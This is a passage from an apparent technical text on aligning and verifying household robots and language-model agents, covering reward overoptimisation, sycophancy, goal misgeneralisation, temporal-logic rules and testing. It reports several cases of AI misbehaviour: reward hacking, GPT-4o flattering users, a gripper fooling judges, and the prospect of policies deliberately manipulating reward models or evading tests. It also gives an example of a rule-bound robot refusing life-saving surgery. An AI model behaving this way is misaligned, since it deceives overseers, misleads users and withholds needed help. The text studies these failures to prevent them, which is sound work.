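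Even a judge who sees everything may rate the same behaviour differently on different occasions. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to walk quickly to a goal without crossing certain cells of a grid. After every step the trainer moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The trainers did not know that the researchers had programmed every step. For two rounds the dog walked straight through the forbidden cells, took a safe detour, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round all the dogs took the detour.

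The first step of that round was therefore identical in every group, but people who had seen the bad dog gave that step an average mark of +9.8, those who had seen the detour before gave −18.3, and those who had seen the best route gave −10.8. Individual marks varied widely, and only the first group differed reliably from the others. Still, the sign of the average mark changed with the dog's earlier behavior, so people were apparently marking improvement.

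A developer who pools ratings from different times can end up with contradictory data. Suppose judges praise the table robot in March for carrying a plate without dropping it, then mark it down in June for carrying a plate slowly. The same movement now has two values in the data, and the reward model has to average them. Treating praise as points to collect can also lead a robot to repeat a loop of movements instead of finishing its task. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that should drive to a flag and a trainer who gives a large reward for each approach and a small penalty for each retreat. If, for illustration, the reward were +10 and the penalty −2, the robot would gain 8 every time it backed away and returned, so it could collect more reward by going back and forth than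 by reaching the flag.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose reading feedback as an estimate of the advantage, the quantity that RECAP uses to label actions good or bad. If carrying the plate slowly is worth 6, its advantage is +2 for a robot that averages 4 and −2 for one that averages 8, so feedback on the same action can change sign without contradiction. They used an algorithm based on this idea to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. The method depends on the trainer knowing accurately how the robot currently behaves. Comparisons may be less affected, since the judge sees both clips at once, but the dog experiment tested only ratings.

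Developers can check for drifting standards by mixing old clips in with new ones, without telling the judges, and seeing whether the old clips get different marks. They can check for hidden failures by giving a second group of judges another camera angle, a longer clip, or the readings from the gripper's force sensor. If the second group reverses many verdicts, the first group's feedback is unsafe to train on. Neither check finds an error that all the judges share under every view they are given, because the judges' high agreement is then not evidence that they are right.

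### From judgements to a reward model

Many reward functions fit any finite set of judgements, so training may settle on what Saisubramanian calls a proxy reward, such as one based on the blue tablecloth in the better clips. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. In other experiments, they had seen trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The table robot might similarly learn that leaving fewer objects is better, a rule that would fit thousands of comparisons but fail when the table held an expensive vase.

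The amount of feedback also matters. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the final result, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

The usual check is to keep some comparisons out of training and see how often the reward model predicts them. Christiano and colleagues held back 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, for each of their models. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but the held-back clips come from the same source as the others, so a shortcut that works on the training comparisons also works on these. A more demanding test uses pairs on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a table with the vase left in place against a bare table with the vase in the bin, though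 it only exposes shortcuts somebody has thought of.

Another method is to train several reward models on different samples of the feedback and look for clips on which they disagree. Christiano and colleagues generally used three models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. If all three models have learned to count objects, their predictions about the vase will agree, so the method won't reveal the mistake.

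Saisubramanian also describes a check made during learning. The system generates explanations of the reward it has inferred from demonstrations, a person says whether they are right, and the system uses the answers to rule out alternatives. This makes it possible to look for a proxy while the reward is still easy to change. But the person can reject only what the explanation reveals, and a short explanation of a large network leaves most of it out.

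### From reward model to policy

Christiano and colleagues saw over-optimisation when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. On the video game Pong, the reward model had learned the value of not losing points but not the value of scoring them, and the policy sometimes learned to repeat the same volley endlessly. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changed gave much better results.

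Gao and colleagues measured the effect. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used the scores of a language model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They then trained smaller reward models to predict which of two answers the larger model scored higher. This let them optimise heavily for a smaller model's score and measure how the larger model's score changed.

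The simplest way to push is best-of-n selection: generate n answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. The divergence between this procedure and taking an answer at random has an exact formula, with natural logarithms:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Writing d for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found that true quality followed

R(d) = d(a − bd) = ad − bd²

where a and b depend on the reward model. The first term is the gain from selecting better answers. The second grows faster, and it represents the damage done as selection favours answers the reward model overrates. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b). True quality peaks there at a²/(4b), and by d = a/b the whole gain has gone.

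Suppose the table robot drafts n plans and carries out the one its reward model scores highest, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. These values are invented, and Gao and colleagues measured text answers rather than robot plans. The peak is at d = 0.8/0.4 = 2, so KL = 4, which corresponds to n ≈ 147 plans.

| Plans drafted (n) | KL | d | True quality above a random plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
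| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.65 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Choosing from ten plans already gives more than four-fifths of the best possible result, and choosing from about 7,500 gives no better a result. The chosen plan's score keeps rising as the number of plans grows, so a developer who watches only that score sees what looks like steady progress.

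Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself, followed a similar curve, d(a − b log d), but needed far more divergence for the same effect. A value of d that is safe for one method is therefore little guide to what is safe for another.

If the reward model's only flaw were random error, selecting more strongly for high scores would still improve quality, but by less than the scores rose. For example, if the score is true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, an answer that scores 2 above average is on average 1 better. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual decline in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. Their larger reward models had smaller values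 of b, meaning that quality suffered less under strong selection.

They also tested the penalty on divergence that developers include in the training objective. In their setting, it worked like stopping training early. The policy ended up at a lower d, but quality at any given d was no better. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty won't move the peak, so a developer still has to find it.

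#### What later work adds

Those experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported the same kind of decline in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted the results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of the shortcuts.

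The open practical question was how far to optimise with a given amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the divergence allowed, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of possible behaviours that are relevant to a given request. M comparisons involve at most 2M behaviours, of which about 2pM are relevant, so feedback cannot identify a behaviour better than the best of those. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average.

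If p is 0.01, an invented value, 10,000 comparisons give log(201) = 5.3, and allowing divergence above 5.3 cannot raise the limit beyond 3.3σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 3.9σ and justify about 2.3 more units of divergence. Feedback has steeply diminishing returns, and a developer who optimises harder without collecting more feedback takes on more risk.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter judge, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly as √(log M), and the data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is less clear. The two fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model, and log M fitted slightly better when the judge's choices were noisy. Under either, the peak gain grows slowly with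 extra feedback.

The judge in these experiments was again a model, and Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work. Gao and colleagues name the same limitation. They take the judge's verdicts as correct, so their curve measures only what is lost between those verdicts and the policy. If a robot fooled the judge by hiding the object behind its gripper, "true" quality on such a curve would keep rising.

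To diagnose this, the developer can pause at several levels of optimisation, have people compare fresh behaviour from each, and plot their verdicts beside the reward model's score. The developer should stop optimising where the two diverge. Retraining the reward model on the new comparisons also helps. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds b · d · log k to true quality. But plots of average quality can hide a rare disaster. If one plan in 10,000 involves putting a pan of oil on a lit stove, a few hundred comparisons will almost certainly not include it.

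### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several of these losses can occur together in a commercial product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

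OpenAI trains such models on a weighted combination of reward signals that measure, for example, correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

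A made-up example shows how this can happen without any signal getting worse. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on thumbs ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the frank answer wins by 0.75 to 0.54, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.60. Testing each signal for accuracy would not reveal the fault, because it is in the weights.

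Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not test for it. The company released the model on the basis of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it was changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

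The A/B test deserved less weight than it received, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal the update had added to training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should be expected to earn them, so this part of the test could confirm that training had worked but not that users were better off. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they were more valuable than they seemed because they were not part of that training signal. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over qualitative concerns even when A/B results look good. The explanation of the cause is OpenAI's own, and the company has not published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time.

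### From training conditions to new ones

A policy can also learn the wrong goal when every judgement and every score was right. In goal misgeneralisation, the policy keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal that coincided with the intended one during training. Suppose the table robot trained in kitchens where the table the user meant was always the nearest. "Clear the table the user means" and "clear the nearest table" then earned the same reward in every episode, so the reward did not favour either goal. In a home where a desk is nearer than the dining table the user means, the robot may skilfully clear the desk instead.

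To tell this failure apart from a bad reward, an engineer can have the reward model score the desk episode. If the score is high, the reward is at fault, and further training would entrench the behaviour. If the score is low, the reward was sound but the policy generalised wrongly, so the agent needs more varied training rather than a new reward. A person should confirm the result, because the episode is also outside the reward model's training conditions and the model may score it wrongly.

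Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a loss of skill. A policy trained by Christiano and colleagues learned to keep level with other cars in a driving game but faltered when the background changed. Failures like that are usually visible, but a robot that smoothly completes the wrong job can look successful to anyone who counts finished tasks and dropped plates.

An agent can also fail in new conditions because it is mistaken about the world, even though it has the right goal. For example, Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, imagines a warehouse robot that trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a promising shortcut. Its learned model of the warehouse predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it. Delgrange proposes, as a research agenda, that a separate verifier treat such routes as uncertified until the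 robot has enough data about them.

It is hard to say how often real robots acquire a wrong goal. In some of the robustness studies, vision-language-action models succeeded at tasks while making little use of the instruction. This is consistent with a wrong goal, but it could equally reflect poor language processing, with no alternative goal.

The best available check is to find what never varied in training and vary it, for instance by moving the desk or letting a child give the order. Each test distinguishes only the goals it was designed to distinguish. Ten yes-or-no features that stayed fixed in training can combine in 1,024 ways, only one of which the training data covered.

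### Whether more capable models recover the intention

These losses plausibly shrink as models improve. A model trained on much of the web has encountered warnings about water near power sockets, and can supply the condition the user left out. Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. The limit derived by Aouad and colleagues doesn't count against this view, because it assumes that everything the agent knows about good behaviour comes from the comparisons, whereas pretrained models already have other knowledge.

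But a model that can infer what people want must still be trained to do it, and the recent failures are mostly failures of that training. GPT-4o was one of the most capable models of its time, but training still moved it towards whatever earned approval. Alpamayo-R1's explanations matched its path less often once NVIDIA rewarded the explanations alone. Replit's agent could restate the freeze it had broken. It isn't obvious that a better grasp of the instruction would have helped in any of these cases.

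Greater capability may even make the later losses worse. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model to almost the same extent. This is mildly reassuring, but both models are small. They also warned that a sufficiently capable policy might manipulate its reward model deliberately, and that their curves could then no longer hold. The gripper fooled its judges by accident, but a policy that can predict what judges will notice has many more ways to fool them. Capable agents may also exploit the scoring of developers' tests, which would make the problem harder to detect before release.

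Capability seems to help most when a request leaves words out and least when the judging is flawed. A developer who says that a new model understands requests better should show how it handles requests with a missing condition. Even if that result is good, the developer should also show how the model's reward compares with new human judgments as optimisation increases.

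## Writing requirements and turning them into checkable rules

A developer can prevent some of these losses by writing down, before release, what the agent must and must not do. The requirements have to cover the dangers of a real home and be precise enough to check, and these two aims often conflict.

### The operating domain and its hazards

Suppose the makers of the invented table robot define its operating domain as one dining table on a level indoor floor, objects of up to 1.5 kg, and requests from adults who live in the home. Children and visitors may be in the room, but there must be no lit candles on the table. Each limit is useful only if the robot can detect when it is breached. The robot can weigh an object by lifting it slightly, and it can probably recognise a flame, but it may not be able to tell a resident's voice from a visitor's. If it can't, the makers should design for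 requests from anyone, because a restriction in the manual won't stop the robot from acting on a visitor's request.

A car leaves its operating domain when snow starts to fall or the road crosses a mapped boundary, while the table robot can leave its domain when someone gives it an instruction such as "clear the table, then give Grandpa his pills".

Engineers list the hazards in the domain and draft a requirement for each. These hazards fall into three kinds: physical action, appropriateness in context, and human expectations.

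| Hazard | How it could lead to harm | Kind | Draft requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper holds a mug of hot tea | The mug tilts and scalds someone | Physical action | Keep the mug within 10° of upright |
| The gripper holds a knife near a person | The blade meets a hand reaching for the salt | Physical action | Within 1 m of a person, hand speed stays below 0.5 m/s |
| A child is near the draining board | The child picks up a knife the robot has put there | Appropriateness in context | Put knives only where a child can't reach them |
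| Another person's medicine is on the table | The owner can't find it and misses a dose | Appropriateness in context | Leave medicine in place unless its owner agrees |
| A parent believes the robot removes hot drinks first | The parent leaves a toddler alone at the table | Human expectations | Announce any hot drink that is still on the table |

Engineers can check the physical requirements by measuring angles, forces and speeds. Appropriateness in context is harder to check, because the robot can carry a pill box gently and accurately to the wrong cupboard. Whether that does harm depends on whose pills they are and when the next dose is due, which force sensors can't detect. A wrong expectation of the robot does harm by changing how people act, so developers have to observe people living with the robot to find it.

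The list also reveals conflicts between requirements. If the medicine is within the child's reach, leaving it there endangers the child, but hiding it could endanger its owner. The makers have to decide in advance which requirement takes priority, or have the robot call an adult. Otherwise the policy will do whatever the feedback happened to favour.

### Explicit rules and written principles

The speed limit near people is an explicit rule that ordinary software can enforce. But it does not cover the medicine, and nobody could write an explicit rule for everything people leave on tables. A written principle such as "respect other people's property" covers the medicine, the laptop and the unopened letter, but a learned model has to judge what the principle requires in each case, and it can judge wrongly.

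Broad principles also give bad results in cases their writers did not foresee. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give the example of a robot that declines to perform life-saving surgery because it strictly follows Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids injuring a human. They instead generated rules from many concrete situations and had a model search for the exceptions. They call the result a robot constitution, which is a list of rules in ordinary language that goes at the start of a model's prompt.

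The process starts with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. A vision-language model proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator makes the change. The vision-language model then writes several contexts for the new image, good and bad instructions for each context, and a rule that would prevent the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The context matters because the same instruction can be right for one robot and wrong for another. Grasping the chainsaw to cut a table leg may suit a demolition robot, but not a robot butler clearing the dining table.

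This produces thousands of overlapping rules. In the merging method that worked best, a program goes through the list and adds a rule only if the constitution does not already cover it and adding it creates no ethical conflict. A language model can then amend each rule. It invents a situation in which the rule gives a bad result, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. For the First Law, the amendment changed a flat ban on injury into a duty to minimise harm.

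To test the constitutions, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark. Given a scene and an instruction, a model must output whether the instruction is undesirable or, if there is a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The researchers compare its answers with people's votes. The full collection has about 2.9 million instructions, nearly all for generating rules. The evaluation part has 2,273, and people labelled 1,140. For one portion of the collection, the researchers took 338,265 injury cases from 2023 American emergency-room records, had a model turn them into scenarios, and weighted them by how often each type of injury occurs. These scenarios are therefore based on real accidents, but ones that happened without robots.

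Amending raised one generated constitution's agreement with human judgement from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, higher than using no constitution or using human-written ones, but this still leaves about one wrong verdict in six. If a robot checked 20 steps and erred independently at that rate, it would have a 97% chance of at least one wrong verdict. Most steps in clearing a table are easier than the benchmark's questions, so the true figure should be lower, but the benchmark is about cases like the knife and the medicine. The agreement percentage also treats a needless refusal and the approval of a dangerous action as equal errors.

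These scores measure judgement about descriptions and images, not a robot's actions. The same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated the rules and many of the test scenes, so a danger that it never produces is likely to be missing from both. Sermanet and colleagues say that people should review any constitution before use, and that theirs are for research, not for deployments that need safety guarantees. The best argument for constitutions is that people can read and change them. For example, a household can add the rule "Ann's pills stay on the table" without retraining the model.

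### One rule in temporal logic

For the explicit rules, engineers need a notation with exact meanings. Temporal logic describes sequences of events precisely enough for a program to check them. In linear temporal logic, which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, the building blocks are facts that are true or false at each moment, such as "the gripper holds a knife". The usual connectives (not, and, or, implies) combine them, and four operators add time:

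| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next moment | The arm is still at the next moment |
| G p | p is true now and always | The robot never holds a knife and a mug together |
| F p | p is true now or at some later moment | The plates are eventually in the sink |
| p U q | q becomes true at some point, and p is true until then | The mug stays upright until it is on the counter |

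These definitions can mislead people who read them as English. For example, U requires its second condition to become true eventually. If "Leave the medicine alone until its owner agrees" is written with U, a robot that leaves the medicine alone all evening while the owner is out violates the formula, even though it obeys the English instruction.

Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and time windows. Let d be the distance in metres from the robot's hand to the nearest person, and v the hand's speed in metres per second. The speed rule is then:

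G(d < 1 → v < 0.5)

An implication is true when its condition is false or its conclusion is true. At every moment, therefore, either the distance must be at least 1 m or the speed must be below 0.5 m/s. Signal temporal logic also yields a number, called robustness, for how comfortably a run satisfies the rule or how badly it breaks it. To calculate it, replace each comparison with its margin, "or" with the larger of the two margins, and "always" with the smallest value over time:

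robustness = min over t of max(d − 1, 0.5 − v)

Suppose the robot records three measurements as it approaches someone:

| Moment | Distance d | Speed v | d − 1 | 0.5 − v | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The smallest value in the last column is −0.05, so the run breaks the rule. At the third moment the hand was 0.05 m/s too fast. At the second moment the robot complied with only 0.05 m/s to spare. A yes-or-no check would not show that margin, which is too small to rely on if the speed sensor can be wrong by 0.1 m/s.

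The formula constrains d and v exactly, but someone still has to choose what they measure. If d is measured from the robot's hand, the robot can satisfy the rule while swinging a 20 cm blade at full speed with the tip 0.8 m from a person. The formula also compares metres with metres per second, so an engineer may need to rescale the margins before treating them as equally serious.

Robustness can reveal problems that a pass rate hides. In *SAFE-SMART*, Sanano, An and colleagues (2025) translated three rules by hand into signal temporal logic and scored 100 runs of a policy that had learned to play a racing game. One rule said that a car leaving the track must return within 60 time steps. The policy obeyed it in 8% of runs. The researchers then added a larger penalty for staying off the track to the reward and retrained the policy. The new policy obeyed the rule in 99% of runs, but its worst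 violation was as severe as before, with a robustness margin of −19 in both cases.

### How accurately models translate requests

Engineers can write standing rules by hand, as Sanano and colleagues did, but a language model would have to translate each new request from a householder because no engineer is there to do it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of specification, verification and enforcement for language-model agents, calls this translation the bottleneck. It reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning on one benchmark.

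The evidence for this figure is weak, by the reviewers' own rating. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026, screened 71 records and included 38 studies. They rated the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from High to Very Low. They rated none of the claims High and seven, including this one, Very Low, which means that the true value is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Even these ratings are lenient, because the reviewers started every claim at High, whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low.

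One person did the original screening. In September three of the reviewers repeated the searches and screened the results separately, and they agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the repeated search returned only 13 of the 38 included studies and found ten eligible studies that the first had missed. The review is still a useful guide to the field, but because of these gaps, exact numbers based on it are unreliable.

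The review took the translation figure from an earlier survey, but the figure originally comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). *Planetarium* tested translation into the planning domain definition language (PDDL), in which a problem file lists the objects, the facts at the start and the goal. A conventional planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The tasks came from three toy worlds, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles.

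Many different files can describe the same problem, so comparing text would reject correct answers. Zuo and colleagues instead turned each file into a graph of objects and facts, filled in facts that the goal implies, and checked whether the graphs matched. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote without examples or further training, 96.1% were valid PDDL, 94.4% had a solution, and 24.8% described the right problem. The best result of any model they tested was 34.2% describing the right problem, from Gemma 2 27B after training on the task. Smaller models without that training did worse than GPT-4o.

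So in about 70% of cases, GPT-4o produced a file that a planner could solve but that did not match the task. These errors are dangerous because everything downstream works normally. Not all of them were misreadings of the request. A significant portion came from models declaring types for objects in worlds whose rules don't use types, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this error. The result is strong evidence that finding a plan is a bad test of a translation, but weaker evidence that models misread three requests in four.

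More recent results vary widely with the benchmark. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini up to three attempts at each problem, with feedback in between. On Planetarium problems, 26.7% of its final files had the right meaning, or 41.7% when the prompt included one worked example. On another benchmark's versions of the same toy worlds, the figures were 84.2% without an example and 71.4% with one. That benchmark generates its descriptions by template from the correct answer, so their wording stays closer to the logic than a householder's will. Rosa and colleagues report the same general pattern for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, whose files often passed the automatic checks but matched the reference less consistently.

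Neither benchmark tests safety rules. Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write well-formed temporal logic formulas more than 90% of the time, but they found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

### A fluent translation that is wrong

Suppose a parent tells the table robot, "Don't carry hot drinks when a child is near", and a model produces:

G(child_near → ¬pick_up_hot_drink)

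The formula is well formed and looks right, but it misses a case. Suppose the robot picks up the tea while the room is empty, a child runs in, and the robot carries the tea over the child's head. The formula is true throughout, because the robot picked nothing up while the child was near.

A program can find this counterexample if an engineer tells it to look for a sequence in which a child is near, the gripper holds a hot drink and the formula is still true. If nobody has thought of that situation, the engineer can get a second, independent translation and have the program search for a sequence on which one formula is true and the other is false.

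A paraphrase turns the formula back into English: "Whenever a child is near, the robot does not pick up a hot drink." A careful reader might notice that this differs from the request, but a busy parent would probably approve it. The paraphrase should come from a fixed template, because a language model given the original request may repeat it instead of describing what the formula requires.

User review works better with a concrete case. "The robot is already holding the tea when a child comes in. May it carry on?" needs no logic to answer, and most parents would say no. The engineer might then write G(child_near → ¬holding_hot_drink), but the robot would break this rule the instant a child appeared, whatever it did next. It needs time to react, like the car that had 60 steps to get back on the track:

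G((child_near ∧ holding_hot_drink) → F[0,3] ¬holding_hot_drink)

Now the robot must let go of the mug within three seconds, so it can satisfy the formula by dropping the mug on the child. The rule has to require that within three seconds the mug is upright on a stable surface, out of the child's reach. In each round, the formula looked correct until an example revealed the fault.

Rosa and colleagues used a model as a critic and compared its verdicts with their own on 24 translations. The critic agreed with them on 13, little better than a coin toss. It accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to replace the parent with a second model for this review.

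But users won't answer questions about tea every time they want the table cleared. Developers have time to carefully review a few standing rules that apply to every request. For single requests, the robot can do a quicker check by saying what it is about to move and where.

### What model checking and proof can establish

Once a rule has the right meaning, a program can check a plan, a monitor or a neural policy against it. Model checking explores every possible run of a simplified model of the system, and either confirms that the rule holds in all of them or returns a run that breaks it. Falsification only searches for a violation, and Manganaris and colleagues stress that failing to find one does not prove that none exists. How much assurance a positive result gives depends on which of the three objects was checked.

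The main limit on verifying a plan is size. If each of 10 objects can be on the table, in the sink or in a cupboard, there are 59,049 arrangements. With 20 objects, there are about 3.5 billion. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. That could be enough for a small table, but not for a software assistant's task with hundreds of steps. The proof also covers only the steps as the model describes them. If "grasp the mug" always succeeds in the model, the proof does not cover the case where a wet mug slips.

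Software assistants sometimes follow a fixed workflow, a diagram of the steps they may take and in what order. Such diagrams are easier to check than plans made up along the way. The review describes a tool called AgentProof that checked 18 workflows and found that 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule requiring human approval. A check like this takes less than a second and doesn't need access to the model's parameters, but it can't check an agent that invents its own steps.

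A runtime monitor is usually a short program, so engineers can often prove exactly what it does. For example, they could prove that the table robot's monitor never passes on a command of 0.5 m/s or more when the reported distance is below 1 m. The proof assumes the reported distance is correct, and it doesn't show that the arm can slow down in time. If the arm needs 0.2 seconds to slow and a person approaches at 1.5 m/s, the person covers 0.3 m in that time, so the monitor must act at 1.3 m or more. For a child running at 3 m/s, it must act at 1.6 m or more. Any proof about the real speed rule must therefore assume something about how fast people move.

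A verifier for a neural policy checks whether any input in a stated range leads to a forbidden output. If it proves that none does, the network is safe on the whole range, including untested inputs. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, and current tools work only on networks far smaller than a vision-language-action model.

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) avoid this problem by splitting the policy between two networks. A large network processes the images and the instruction and reduces them to a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network chooses the action from those numbers and direct readings such as distances to obstacles. The small network has two layers of 32 units and a few thousand parameters, compared with about 5 billion in π0.7. The verifier checks the small network for every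 value the large network could send, so within a certified range of sensor readings, the robot stays within its safety rules even if the large network completely misinterprets the instruction.

The certificate is slightly weaker than a full proof because it shows only that, with high probability, at most a fraction ρ of the certified inputs are unsafe. Some inputs are more common than others, so Corsi and colleagues bound the rate of violations by ρ × D × μ, where μ is the certified share of the input space and D measures how heavily the robot's inputs are concentrated in its most frequent situations. With illustrative values of ρ = 0.001 and μ = 0.9, the bound is 0.09% of steps if the robot meets all situations equally often (D = 1), and 4.5% if D is 50. A table robot spends most of its day in a small part of the input space, with its arm over a table and people close by, so its makers would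 need a much smaller ρ.

The researchers recorded no safety violations in three simulated domains, with a backup mechanism that replaced unsafe actions outside the certified range. The rules concerned obstacles and boundaries, which range and position sensors measure directly. Those sensors can't tell a mug of hot tea from a mug of pencils. The split therefore protects people from collisions but leaves hazards such as hot tea and medicine to the large network, which nobody can verify.

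### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most ambitious use of proof, a research programme in which developers build three things besides the agent. A world model describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the agent meets the specification according to the world model.

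For the table robot, the world model might include the chance that a mug slips, the way hot tea spreads, and the movements of a child. The specification might require the chance of hot tea reaching a person to stay below one in a million per task. With such a proof, the argument would rest on the world model and the specification, which people can read and dispute. Nobody would need to understand the robot's billions of parameters or trust that testers had tried the right cases.

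The usual objection is that the proof can be no better than those documents. Tsai and colleagues imagined a lamp whose cord is caught round the handle of a glass pitcher. If the world model leaves out cords, the verifier can produce a valid proof that moving the lamp is safe. If the specification requires "not holding" where it should require "upright on a stable surface", the proof covers a robot that drops tea on children. "Another person's medicine" would be even harder to define formally. And if no one can write the world model by hand, so the developer trains a neural network to learn it, that network needs assurance too.

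Supporters can reply that a world model can cover the worst case instead of predicting where the child will go. The model lets the child run anywhere at up to 3 m/s, and the robot must be safe in every case. This works well for the speed rule, which needs only a wider margin, but badly for longer actions. During a five-second carry, a child at that speed can cover 15 m, so the robot could not carry tea while a child was anywhere in the house. A less cautious model would have to predict where children actually go, which the worst-case approach was meant to avoid.

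The objection therefore limits the proposal without refuting it. Proof is realistic for rules like the speed limit, where a few measurements describe the danger and the worst case is tolerable. But Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formal guarantees for everything a language-model agent does in a task. They also cite one study in which blocking individual unsafe actions rarely led to the agent completing the task safely. Even a narrow proof requires figures for how often a wet mug slips and how quickly the arm stops, and engineers can get those only by testing the robot.

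## Testing the agent before release

To learn how the table robot handles the risks of scalds, knives and missing medicine, a tester has to start from the hazard list and set up scenes in which those harms could happen. Clearing a hundred ordinary tables will mostly show how well the robot handles plates. According to *Verification of the learned model*, the University of York's guidance for makers of autonomous systems, the evidence should cover every operating scenario the maker has defined, and the test data should be separate from the training data.

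### From hazards to scenarios

One hazard on the list is that the robot moves another person's medicine. In the basic test, the tester puts dirty plates and a pill box on a table and asks the robot to "clear the table". Before the first run, the tester writes down what counts as a failure, in this case moving the box without its owner's agreement.

The tester then varies the wording ("tidy up", "get all this off here, we're eating in five minutes"), the scene (the box beside the plates, under a napkin, inside a cup) and the person asking (the owner, the owner's husband, a visitor, a child). Five wordings, six scenes and four people make 120 combinations for this hazard alone. Thirty well-chosen runs can cover every pairing of wording and scene, wording and person, and scene and person, but they can still miss a failure that occurs only with one particular combination of all three.

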